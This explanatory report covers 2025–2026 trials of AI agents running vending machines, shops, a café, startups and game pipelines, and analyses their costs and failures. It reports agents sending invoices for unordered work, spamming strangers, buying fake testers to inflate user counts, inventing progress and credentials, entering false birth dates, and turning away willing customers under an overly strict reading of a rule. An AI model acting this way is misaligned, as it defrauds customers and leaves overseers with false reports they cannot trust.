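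By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of just over $14,000. Andon Labs says in its *Safety Report* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold $50 of store credit for $1 during a "Happy Hour". A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit itself. It also agreed to sell someone a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own estimate, the agent had taken orders for goods worth about $493,000 in return for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders.

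These customers were unusually hostile. Many worked in AI and enjoyed tricking the machines, often several times a day. Ordinary office workers would probably do less damage, but a business on the open internet would also attract people looking for free goods.

### How the shop became profitable

The second phase went much better. In its December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic reports that it had largely eliminated weeks with a loss. By then the agent was running machines in San Francisco, New York and London. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the published chart shows heavy losses in April and May and a profit in every week from October. Some products still lost money, such as the shop's branded hats, which lost about 50%. Anthropic doesn't mention the cost of running the models.

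Between the phases, Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They also gave the agent customer records, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. Payment links let it collect money before ordering.

Anthropic says that making the agent follow a procedure was one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, it had answered requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new instructions required it to research both before replying. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but the agent could keep its promises.

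The shop also got a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price of an item, while a discount gave up only part of it. Cash rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management.

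Both ran on the same model, so the boss had most of the same weaknesses as its employee. The two agents sometimes spent the night sending each other messages about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which made branded clothing and other merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic says this was partly because the third agent had a separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks.

People were responsible for almost all of this progress. They read the records of what had gone wrong, changed the tools and instructions, and supplied better models, which is work the agent would do in a self-improvement loop. Other help came from outside the software. Some tungsten cubes became profitable, which was much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, and the staff grew tired of pressing for discounts. The results show that a shop can go from losses to profits without its agent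 learning to improve itself, but not how much the new models and tools each contributed, because they arrived during the same months.

The better agent still needed people to step in. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both Claudius and Cash supported the idea until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim that staff had elected a colleague as chief executive, and the people running the project had to put Cash back in charge.

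Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

### A boutique in San Francisco

In 2026, Andon Labs moved from office fridges to shops with rent and employees. Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave a debit card to an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and told it to make a profit.

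Luna found painters and contractors, designed a logo, chose the stock and hired staff. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) describes the hiring. The agent had its job adverts online within five minutes, about a hundred people applied, and it interviewed 20 of them by video call, doing most of the talking. It didn't volunteer that it was an AI, but it said so when an applicant asked why its camera was off.

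Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found in April that the employees greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna writes their schedules, which caused trouble from the start. It also kept ordering candles. Luna predicted that the store would make a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

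etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the shop run by the AI agent Luna had sales of roughly $20,000 in its first five months or so. A little over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, and about $20,000 had gone to Anthropic in fees for the model. Sales averaged about $4,000 a month, just over half the rent, so the shop would have lost money even if its stock, staff and software had been free. Its high prices may be one reason, since Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

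The loss is probably larger than the drop in the bank balance. If the account fell by $40,000 while $20,000 came in, about $60,000 went out. Five months' rent and the model fees come to $57,500, which would leave $2,500 for wages and stock. Andon Labs must have paid some of these bills from elsewhere.

Petersson has said Luna has full autonomy apart from the lease. But Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases, and etailment reports that they stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

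The most widely reported decision, Luna's dismissal of an employee in August, also depended on people. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs' staff reminded it of the policy and asked it to look at the employee's record again. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is the legal employer, according to *Kom för sent till jobbet* (Habbe, 2026).

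By then Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8, according to an Andon Labs post that appears in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*. A newer model had not solved the memory problem. A simple program that counted late arrivals and showed Luna the policy each time might have solved it, much as the cost column in Project Vend made it harder to sell at a loss.

### A café in Stockholm

In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Baristas made the coffee and took instructions from Mona over Slack. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes a competent start in which Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with bakeries and got a permit for outdoor seating.

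Mona handled daily ordering badly. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee blamed the limited context window, because Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of it. Other mistakes had little to do with memory. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on Mona's order of 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona suggested using a high-speed oven until staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

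Swedish businesses often identify people through BankID, a digital identity that an AI cannot have. Vedomosti reports that Mona therefore chose an electricity supplier that didn't ask for it, instead of looking for the cheapest, and signed a three-year fixed-price contract. The café may overpay for electricity until 2029 as a result.

| Business | Period in 2026 | Sales | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|
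| Andon Market | April to mid-September | about $20,000 | budget down by about $40,000, plus bills paid from elsewhere |
| Andon Café | first month | $5,700 | over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget |
| Andon Café | opening until its change of model | about $9,000 | about $38,000 |

The last row comes from *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* (פוהורילס, 2026), which reported in August that Andon Labs had moved Mona from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5. The original budget and the sales together could not have covered $38,000, so the café must have needed more money. Its first month brought in more than 60% of all sales under Gemini, and curiosity about the new café may have helped.

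The café remained unprofitable after the change of model. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the model's fees equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

One of Mona's decisions helps explain this. In summer, the café had to throw away unsold pastries, so Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

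Waste fell, so the decision worked by Mona's measure. The harm was harder to see because a till records unsold pastries but not customers who walk out. Claude Opus 4.8 shrank its simulated store in MerchantBench in much the same way. The baristas knew what was going wrong at the café, but telling Mona would help only if the agent gave that report more weight than its sales records.

### Invented progress at HurumoAI

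People can count a shop's stock, but managers of a software company get most of their information from reports, which an agent can make up. The journalist Evan Ratliff ran into this problem when he founded HurumoAI, a startup staffed almost entirely by agents, for his podcast *Shell Game*. He shared the role of chief executive with an agent named Kyle, and agents also headed technology, marketing and human resources. The company's main aim was to build an app.

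Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that Ash, the technology chief, once announced a 40% improvement in mobile performance although nobody had done any development work. Kyle claimed to have a Stanford degree and said the company had raised more than a million dollars. Ratliff estimated that 10% of what the agents told him was made up.

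These inventions lasted because they went into the agents' memories, which the agents later retrieved as facts. A self-improvement loop that relied on such records would have counted Ash's 40% as a success and kept whatever seemed to have caused it. The loops in the coding experiments avoided much of this problem because a separate program ran the tests. At HurumoAI, Ratliff had to do the checking, and he found that being the only human executive gave him more work.

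The agents also had trouble telling when to stop. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using up $30 of model credit before he shut them down. On real projects, however, they generally stopped working unless he kept prompting them. They also managed a human intern poorly. They forgot tasks they had given her, and the marketing chief dismissed her by voicemail and then wrote to her as if she still worked there.

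Still, with a tightly structured process, the agents produced a working prototype within three months. The app, Sloth Surf, browses the web for people who want to procrastinate and sends them a summary. As of May 2026, it had some users, but the company had made no money, and Kyle was pitching to investors without success.

### Swan and the work its founders kept

Swan AI, which sells software for finding and contacting potential customers, has had much more commercial success. Its co-founder Amos Bar-Joseph calls it an "autonomous business", though its three founders work there full time. In Indie Hackers' *Building an autonomous business and closing in on $1M ARR*, he says Swan won more than 200 customers in about a year and was approaching $1 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. All of Swan's figures come from its founders.

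Bar-Joseph says that agents handled 70% of customer interactions. Customer support is the best-documented part of this, and there Swan built a loop that learned from new answers. The agent started with 20 written answers, which resolved about 15% of some 200 questions a week. When it had no answer, it asked the founders privately and passed their reply on to the customer. The founders then added a feature that saved each new answer for reuse. The collection grew to 180 answers, and the share of questions the agent resolved rose to 70%.

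This loop works because people correct it, and it also fits the pattern of shrinking gains. If the number of questions stayed at 200 a week, the first 20 answers resolved about 30 questions a week, or 1.5 each. The next 160 resolved another 110, or about 0.7 each, presumably because the founders wrote down the most common answers first. When the agent was resolving 70% of questions, it still passed about 60 a week to the founders.

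People still did all the selling. Bar-Joseph says that two founders reached their limit at 267 demonstration calls a week, and that one in five calls led to a sale. That would be over 50 new customers a week, enough to reach 200 in under a month. So either 267 was a brief peak, or it includes calls that people requested but the founders never held.

Swan's founders decided to redesign the product and the sales process so that customers could sign up without a demonstration, which removed most of these calls and solved the bottleneck. They also brought in nearly all their customers through posts on LinkedIn. An agent helps Bar-Joseph write his posts, but he says he never publishes anything the agent wrote alone.

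### Skyfall's AI chief executive

Skyfall AI says its agents both manage businesses and improve the software they run on, which comes closer to the full claim. In July 2026, it announced that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million, put an AI in charge and double the business's revenue in six months. Earlier "AI chief executives", such as the robot Mika at the drinks company Dictador, only supported people's decisions, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*.

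Skyfall's founders built Maluuba, a deep learning company that Microsoft bought in 2017. They argue that language models learn patterns in text but are poor at planning long-term and making risky decisions under uncertainty. Part of their evidence is Mini Amusement Parks, a business simulator they published in 2025, in which people ran a theme park several times better than the leading language-model agents. SoylentNews' *Startup Plans to Buy a Company* mentions another Skyfall test, Morpheus, in which existing models did much worse once the market or customers' behaviour changed.

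Skyfall's answer is a "world model", which predicts what will happen after a given action. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) explains the term through models that learn from physical and spatial data, but Skyfall's version for businesses is a program, built from a company's records, that describes how customers, product use, revenue and costs affect each other. Before paying for an advertising campaign, for example, the system can use the program to compare a cheap campaign that brings many visitors with a more expensive one aimed at likely buyers. Afterwards, the system compares the forecast with actual sales and corrects the program.

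The idea has some support outside Skyfall, since a program with fixed rules beat every language model in CEO-BENCH. But that program drew on many simulated runs, while a small company has only its own short history to learn from. A model of the Stockholm café built from its sales records would have had no data on customers who left without buying food, so following it might have left the display case just as empty.

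By November, Skyfall had bought three businesses instead of one and put them under a system called Steve. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports the first results, all from the company itself:

- One business raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%.
- Another was still 3% below its level at the time of purchase. Skyfall AI describes it as stable after five years of decline, which would be an achievement if it lasts.
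- The third had been under Steve for only a week.

The first business has already passed the target Skyfall set in July. But Skyfall reports growth for the last quarter and says Steve had been running the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. Skyfall publishes no dollar amounts and doesn't name the businesses. A very small business can double its revenue with a few new customers, and a new owner with money to spend might achieve that without any AI.

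Skyfall gives two examples of self-improvement. In the first, Steve tested different emails to customers and changed its instructions to follow the most successful ones. In the second, two agents kept handing a website update back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the necessary access. Steve then changed its harness so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Both changes are useful, and an agent made them in a real business, while Project Vend has no comparable example. But fixing a deadlock only restores work that should have happened anyway, and two examples are too few to show compounding. Skyfall plans public dashboards that list these edits along with each business's goals and results, which could help outsiders judge whether the improvements compound.

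Steve also works within limits that people set. Before each action, a policy engine checks the owner's rules, then lets the action proceed, notifies the owner, asks for approval or blocks it. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 without approval. Skyfall is spending another $2 million on five startups that it says will run "completely autonomously", but in the same announcement it says a human owner still sets the direction and makes the critical decisions.

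### The jobs that people kept

Physical work probably took up the most hours in the shops, but it doesn't require people to be in charge, since Luna and Mona could hire staff for it. Law and identity checks took little time, as somebody has to sign a lease only once every three years, but a more capable model doesn't remove the need for someone accountable. NextView, an investor in Skyfall, expected people there to sign the legal papers, set up the first systems and file the taxes.

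Jobs that people kept because of the agents' limited ability, by contrast, came up repeatedly, often without warning, and somebody had to notice the mistake before correcting it. These jobs are also the most likely to shrink as models and harnesses improve, as pricing did between the two phases of Project Vend. Approval of large purchases is harder to classify, because owners might give it up once they trust the agent or keep it as they would with a human manager.

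| Job that stayed with people | Where | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stocking shelves, making coffee, delivering goods | Project Vend, Andon Market, Andon Café | Physical work |
| Signing the lease | Andon Market | Law |
| Acting as the legal employer | Andon Market | Law |
| Signing legal papers and filing taxes | Skyfall's July plan | Law |
| Using services that require BankID | Andon Café | Identity checks |
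| Keeping a LinkedIn profile, after the site banned the agents | HurumoAI | Identity checks |
| Noticing breaches of labour or contract law | Andon Market, Project Vend | Ability |
| Stopping ruinous deals and rescuing the agent from tricksters | Project Vend, Andon Labs' vending machines | Ability |
| Checking that reported work exists, and restarting stalled work | HurumoAI | Ability |
| Answering new support questions | Swan | Ability: only the founders knew the answers |
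| Holding sales calls | Swan | Probably ability; the founders never handed them to an agent |
| Redesigning tools and procedures | Project Vend | Ability, though nobody asked the agent to do it |
| Approving large purchases | Project Vend, Andon Market | Owner's precaution, because of doubts about ability |
| Setting goals and making critical decisions | Skyfall | Owner's choice |

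## Businesses run unattended with real money

Three trials in 2026 removed most of the people who had still been doing these jobs. The agents got real money, a working set of tools, and between one and just over three days to earn something. Of the 23 businesses they ran, only five sold anything, and none made a profit.

### One day to grow an app

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents on real businesses, put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of the iPhone app GutCheck for 24 hours. GutCheck is a toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and it had 61 users. According to Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent had unlimited use of the model, a Mac mini with administrator rights, an email address, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. Its task, in short, was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

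*GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) reports that the full instruction was harsher. It told the agent that this was the company's final review, that the company would close permanently without significant growth in revenue and users, and that unspent money would count for nothing. The harness also sent the message "continue" at intervals to keep the agent working.

Saul began by checking the cash, users and subscriptions. It found parts of the app to improve, but decided that finding users was a better use of the day than programming. It then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to promote the app. Its browser tools couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. It emailed Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a patient support group, who allowed it to promote the app on the group's forum. When a bot check blocked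 Saul, Roberts agreed to post the message himself.

As the deadline approached, Saul sent many emails to people who had signed up to test the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, from $4.99 a year to free. It also ordered 50 testers from TestFi, a user-testing service, to raise the user count, and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy the app. When neither of its cards worked, it spent three hours persuading TestFi by email to accept a bank transfer. The 24 hours ran out before any testers arrived. Saul lost another three hours when Chrome used up the computer's memory, a problem it never noticed.

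GutCheck finished with 66 users and no new revenue. An app already on the App Store may gain five users in a day without any intervention, so Saul may not have caused even this small increase.

Bottleneck Labs' headline puts the loss at $447, but the agent's cash fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, which matches the price of the TestFi campaign. The other $347.50 probably went on fees for running the model. Saul's calls contained 320.7 million tokens of input. In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, thezvi gives the model's list price as $5 per million tokens, which would bring the total to about $1,600. But an agent resends much of the same text with every call, and providers usually charge far less for repeated text, so an average of $1.08 per million tokens, which would explain the $347.50, is plausible. If the $347.50 did go on these fees, running Saul cost three and a half times as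 much as everything it bought.

### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs then let seven models, including Qwen 3.8, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse, choose and run their own businesses (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, September 2026). Each agent had $300, a Mac mini, an email address, an account with the payment company Stripe and 72 hours. It also had better browsing tools, meant to get past the bot checks that had stopped Saul. The instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

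The seven agents made no money, apart from $5 that Grok paid itself. Their combined bank balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, so they spent about $360 on transactions. Inference cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent, which is more than each agent's starting capital.

Qwen set up a service called CodeProbe that checks public code repositories for problems. It emailed free reports to the repositories' owners until its email provider limited its messages, then bought a second email service and sent another 113 emails before that provider blocked it too. The agent then noticed that Stripe emails customers when a business invoices them. It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that an invoice was a legitimate way to follow up on a free report.

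Qwen's invoices came to $12,350, and Grok 4.5 used the same trick to invoice another $81, for a total of $12,431. Bottleneck Labs cancelled every invoice and stopped both runs before the full 72 hours were up.

Grok's own business rewrote résumés. It collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and emailed them so persistently that one started a public thread to ask who else was getting the spam. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours, wrote to 20 prospects and got no replies. Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row by setting its computer to wait before the next step. Almost every agent spent most of its time paused in this way.

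The agents had one small success. A developer tried CodeProbe and, in exchange for a free audit, wrote on X that he found it useful. The service may therefore have been worth something, although nobody paid for it.

### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

In the third trial, Andon Labs gave the agents more money and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 for each business (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The businesses ran on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for autonomous companies. Each had a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start other agents to help.

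The agents weren't allowed to contact strangers to sell to them. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $18 | $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $95 | $503 | $203 |
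| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $130 | $311 | $256 |

The averages are calculated from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. An AI-written summary in SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026) incorrectly states that only Claude earned revenue. Andon Labs lists one sale for ClearLoad, a business run by Gemini. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) correctly attributes 11 of the 12 sales to Claude.

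Astra came first because it did so little. Its advertising came to just $65 for each business, and it would not agree to websites' terms of service for the companies it ran. It also turned away willing customers because it interpreted the 24-hour rule very strictly. Andon Labs says it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", though 新智元 reports that Andon Labs attributed Astra's conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The pessimism was justified on the figures alone, since leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all fifteen businesses.

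Gemini 4 Neon needed the least help, but it twice entered made-up birth dates in sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date.

The businesses may not have been completely unattended. Faisal says the rules allowed no human help, but also reports that Astra requested it 21 times and that Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a person.

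### What each dollar has to bring back

A company that pays for its own growth has to earn more than a dollar for every dollar it spends. Let *r* be the revenue that one dollar of spending brings in. If the company starts with capital *C*₀ and spends all its money in every round, then after *n* rounds it has

*C*ₙ = *C*₀ × *r*ⁿ.

With *r* = 1.1, the money doubles in a little over seven rounds. With *r* = 0.41, $1,000 becomes $410, then $168, then $69. Whether *r* is above 1 can depend on which costs are counted, and inference is the easiest one to leave out:

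| Trial | Revenue | Spending without inference | Revenue per dollar | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GutCheck, July | $0 | $99.50 | $0 | probably $347.50 |
| Seven agents, September | $0 | $360 | $0 | about $2,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | $698 | $1,711 | $0.41 | not published |
| Gemini 4 Neon, December | $128 | $1,410 | $0.09 | not published |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | $0 | $447 | $0 | not published |

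For the December trial, spending is each model's revenue plus its total loss. (Astra's total matches the headline loss in July only by coincidence.) The 15 businesses together took in $826 and spent $3,568, which is 23 cents of revenue per dollar spent. Including inference costs would lower that figure.

Even if *r* were above 1, the growth would come from self-improvement only if the agent's own changes raised *r*, or at least kept it above 1 as the easiest customers to win ran out. None of the three trials could show this, because none measured *r* over several rounds of reinvestment.

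Some businesses came closer to making a profit than the averages suggest. Fable's Rescheck Desk spent $450 and sold four energy-code reports to builders for a total of $316. It lost $134, making back 70 cents for each dollar spent. Two more sales at the same price would have made it profitable before inference costs. A business that averages six sales per period will still make four or fewer about 29% of the time, so Rescheck Desk may have been unlucky. But it is also the best of 15 results, picked afterwards, so it could equally have been lucky. Fable's funeral programme business did much worse, spending $841, or about $420 per customer, to make two sales worth a total of $338.

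Fable's websites also turned only 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people, according to Faisal. If Fable had reached 4% with the same clicks and average price, it would have earned about $1,640 on spending of $1,711, or 96 cents per dollar. That is still a small loss, even before inference costs and any cost of filling the extra orders. To make money, Fable would also have had to choose more expensive products or find cheaper clicks.

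Inference costs could rule out whole kinds of business. If Saul's model did cost $347.50 a day, running it without a break would cost about $127,000 a year. GutCheck would need more than 25,000 subscribers paying $4.99 a year to cover this, before Apple's commission. An owner could run the agent for an hour a day instead, and prices may fall, but a small app can't pay for an agent that runs around the clock at this price. Andon Market had the same problem on a larger scale, with model fees about as high as its sales.

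### Products without customers

Within hours, the agents had set up websites, payment pages and services that at least looked usable, but they had much more trouble getting anyone to see them.

This was most obvious in September, when the seven agents together bought 76 views of their advertisements and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Even if each visitor had a 4% chance of buying, there was a 64% chance that nobody would. The lack of revenue is therefore almost no evidence of whether the services were any good.

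Part of the obstacle is that advertising platforms and forums try to block bots to prevent spam. A human founder would get past most of their checks in minutes. Bottleneck Labs also supplied some faulty tools. Saul's browser software got it blocked on almost every site, and its bank's card-issuing system was broken. A company could fix these problems once and then leave the agent alone. But better browsing tools in September did not bring in a single customer, so access was probably not the whole problem.

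In the December trial, agents could buy advertisements, and all 12 sales came through Google Ads. But attracting visitors cost more than the businesses earned from them. A three-day-old business has no reputation, returning customers or place in search results, so it has to pay for nearly all its visitors.

### Spam or sleep

When agents can't advertise, the cheapest ways left to look for customers are to email strangers or wait for someone to turn up. Both behaviours appeared in September, and the instructions may have encouraged them. 褚 reports that readers of the July trial disagreed about its instruction. Many thought it was practically a request to cheat, since buying fake users makes sense if unspent money is worthless and nothing after the deadline counts. Others replied that pressure doesn't excuse deception, and that the agent could have said the task was impossible. Bottleneck Labs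 had also set no limits on how many emails the agent could send or how often it could change the price.

The threat of closure can't be the whole explanation, because the spam was worse under the September instruction, which contains no such threat in the short form that Bottleneck Labs quotes. That instruction was to make as much money as possible, and it does not mention the people who receive the emails.

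If the recipients had paid just 3% of the $12,431 that Qwen invoiced, the seven agents would have earned more than they spent on transactions. Some people do pay invoices without checking them. A self-improvement loop that selected agents by revenue would then have kept the invoices as the most successful strategy in the trial, before any refunds or fraud claims arrived.

Andon Labs banned its agents from contacting strangers, which ruled this option out, and they earned $826 without it. The ban may also have made waiting more attractive. An agent that only waits harms nobody, but it can't find out what sells. Most of the September agents still had most of their money and could have used their idle hours to try a second product.

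### How much three days can show

Defenders of the agents have a good case that these trials were too short. Founders normally need weeks or months to build something, test ways of selling it and see whether customers come back, and most new firms lose money at first. A human founder with GutCheck, $350 and one day might well have earned nothing too. In July, a reader quoted by 褚 dismissed the exercise as an advertisement, and other readers pointed out that it was a single run with no control group.

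A short deadline also reduces the return on the kind of spending a new firm needs most. Suppose $100 of advertising reveals whether a product will sell, and one product in ten will then earn $50 a day. The test would bring in about $1,800 on average over a year (0.1 × $50 × 365), but only $15 over three days. Astra's reluctance to advertise was therefore reasonable in a 77-hour contest, but it would be a poor strategy for a company meant to last.

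The small budgets had a similar effect. With $300, an agent can't afford to fail at many ideas, buy stock or hire a salesperson. Andon Labs' rules also banned writing to strangers, which is how many small firms find their first clients, and required agents to deliver everything within a day, which few firms could do. The businesses opened just before Christmas, a better time for a Santa service than for most others. Each model had only five businesses, so a few extra sales could have changed the ranking of the three models.

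These objections weaken the trials as evidence that agents can't run a business, but they aren't evidence that agents can. They also don't excuse every failure, because sending invoices for work nobody ordered would be just as bad three months into a trial. More time might even have made the results worse, since Bottleneck Labs had to stop two of its seven agents before the 72 hours were up.

According to Faisal, Andon Labs concludes that leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Andon Labs also runs Pion, so it has an interest in saying that they are close. The best model's 41 cents per dollar is more than the zero in the September trial, but the two trials used different models, budgets, rules and tools, so they can't establish a trend.

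The longer tests with real money, such as Andon Market and Project Vend, involved people as well as the agent. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Petersson says Andon Labs wants to automate every part of an organisation and doesn't mind when some parts fail, because that shows how far away a fully automated company is. There seems to be no published trial of an agent running a real business unattended for longer than 77 hours, and no documented case of one making a profit.

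## Game development pipelines as a test of the claim

Most of the businesses in these trials sold a report or a simple online service. A computer game is harder to make because code, art, sound, design and testing all have to fit together in one product. Many developers and researchers use games to find out how much an agent can do alone. Many faults, such as a car that drives sideways, are immediately visible. A small game needs no warehouse or lease, because players download it or open it in a browser. A broken game usually does little harm beyond annoying its players.

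*GameDevBench* (2026), published in February, claims to be the first benchmark to test agents on work inside a game engine, the software that handles a game's graphics, physics and controls. It suggests that nobody had studied this because it seemed inconceivable until recently. By November, researchers had published about a dozen more benchmarks.

### No automatic score for fun

The available evaluators for games cover only part of what matters. A test can confirm that a key makes the character jump, but not that jumping is fun or that anyone would pay for the game. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) describes the resulting bottleneck, in which programs now produce games faster than people can play them, and the qualities that make a game good are as hard to inspect as ever.

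Researchers therefore use substitutes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Game Creator*, have an agent write small programs that play each version of a game at different skill levels, and record how often these programs win and how long they play. Higher numbers aren't always better. A game is dull if every player wins and frustrating if nobody does, and a long session can mean that the program explored the whole map or got stuck in a corner. The researchers check for such cases but accept that a program's playing time doesn't show whether people would enjoy the game.

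### From brief to player data

*From a Ramble to a Game* presents a pipeline that its developer built so their son and daughter could describe a game out loud and then play it. Software transcribes the child's recording, and an agent turns the transcript into a creative brief. Agents then design and build the game by repeatedly choosing what to work on next, planning it in phases and carrying out the plan. Nobody steps in until the game is ready.

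Claude Code Game Studios, a free set of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, organises the same work like a large company. It has 49 roles, with directors at the top, department leads below them and specialists at the bottom. A critique, also titled *Claude Code Game Studios*, objects that all 49 share one session and that the "independent" reviewers are the same model with different prompts. That is slightly overstated, because the roles are split across three Claude models and a programmer role gets its own context when it starts. But the directors who review a design together run on the same model, so they probably miss the same things, as Claudius and its boss did in Project Vend. The user also has to approve every file before an agent writes it, so this is a tool for a developer and can't run unattended.

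The visual novel *Tidewater Cove* falls between these two. *Headless Game Development with Claude Code and Godot* describes how the game's developer gave the agent two personas to consult. Morgan, a product manager, could set priorities, fix bugs and make creative decisions within written guidelines, but had to ask before spending money or making major changes to the story. Elena, a 29-year-old reader of cosy mysteries who had never played a visual novel, represented the customer. Her feedback helped the developer find confusing passages, but it is a model's guess at what such a reader would think.

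For the code, the agent needs an engine that it can run without clicking through menus. The developer of *Tidewater Cove* used Godot, which works from the command line, and never opened the Godot editor after the initial setup. When the developer complained that the branching story was hard to follow, the agent built a visual story editor, which it then used in its own later work.

A lack of art used to stop hobby projects like the ramble pipeline, whose developer admits to having no artistic skill. The pipeline's agents now get characters and scenery from PixelLab, a service that draws game art from written descriptions, and similar services can supply sound. The results are worse than a professional's but good enough for a hobby.

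Automated play is harder, because a language model takes too long over each decision to play a fast game. In the ramble pipeline, the model acts as a commander that looks at the game now and then and sets a strategy, such as running to the health potion. A simple program, the soldier, presses the keys. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in its system, Play2Evolve. When the model GPT-6 Sol chose every move itself, it triggered 83.9% of the events the researchers had listed and used about a million tokens per game. When it instead wrote a program to play, with notes from earlier sessions, it triggered the same share using about 235,000 tokens, not counting those used to make the notes.

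The ramble pipeline's instructions also require agents to look at the game, judging screenshots as well as passing the tests. But a model can look at a fault without recognising it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a developer says Claude Fable 5 built a world with cars that drove sideways and a boat in a yard, and noticed neither until a person pointed them out. Screenshots can also miss things that happen between them. In one of Mao and colleagues' games, a boxer crouched and stood up again between two of the images that the judging model received.

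When Play2Evolve repairs a fault, one agent decides whether the cause is in the art, the code or both. Another agent then produces up to two corrected versions of the whole game. A judging model compares recordings of the new versions with the old version, and the system keeps a new version only if the repair worked and nothing important broke.

Releasing a game takes almost no work. Each approved change to *Tidewater Cove* goes automatically to the online shop itch.io, and Vibedgames, a free toolkit for making games with agents, publishes a game with one command.

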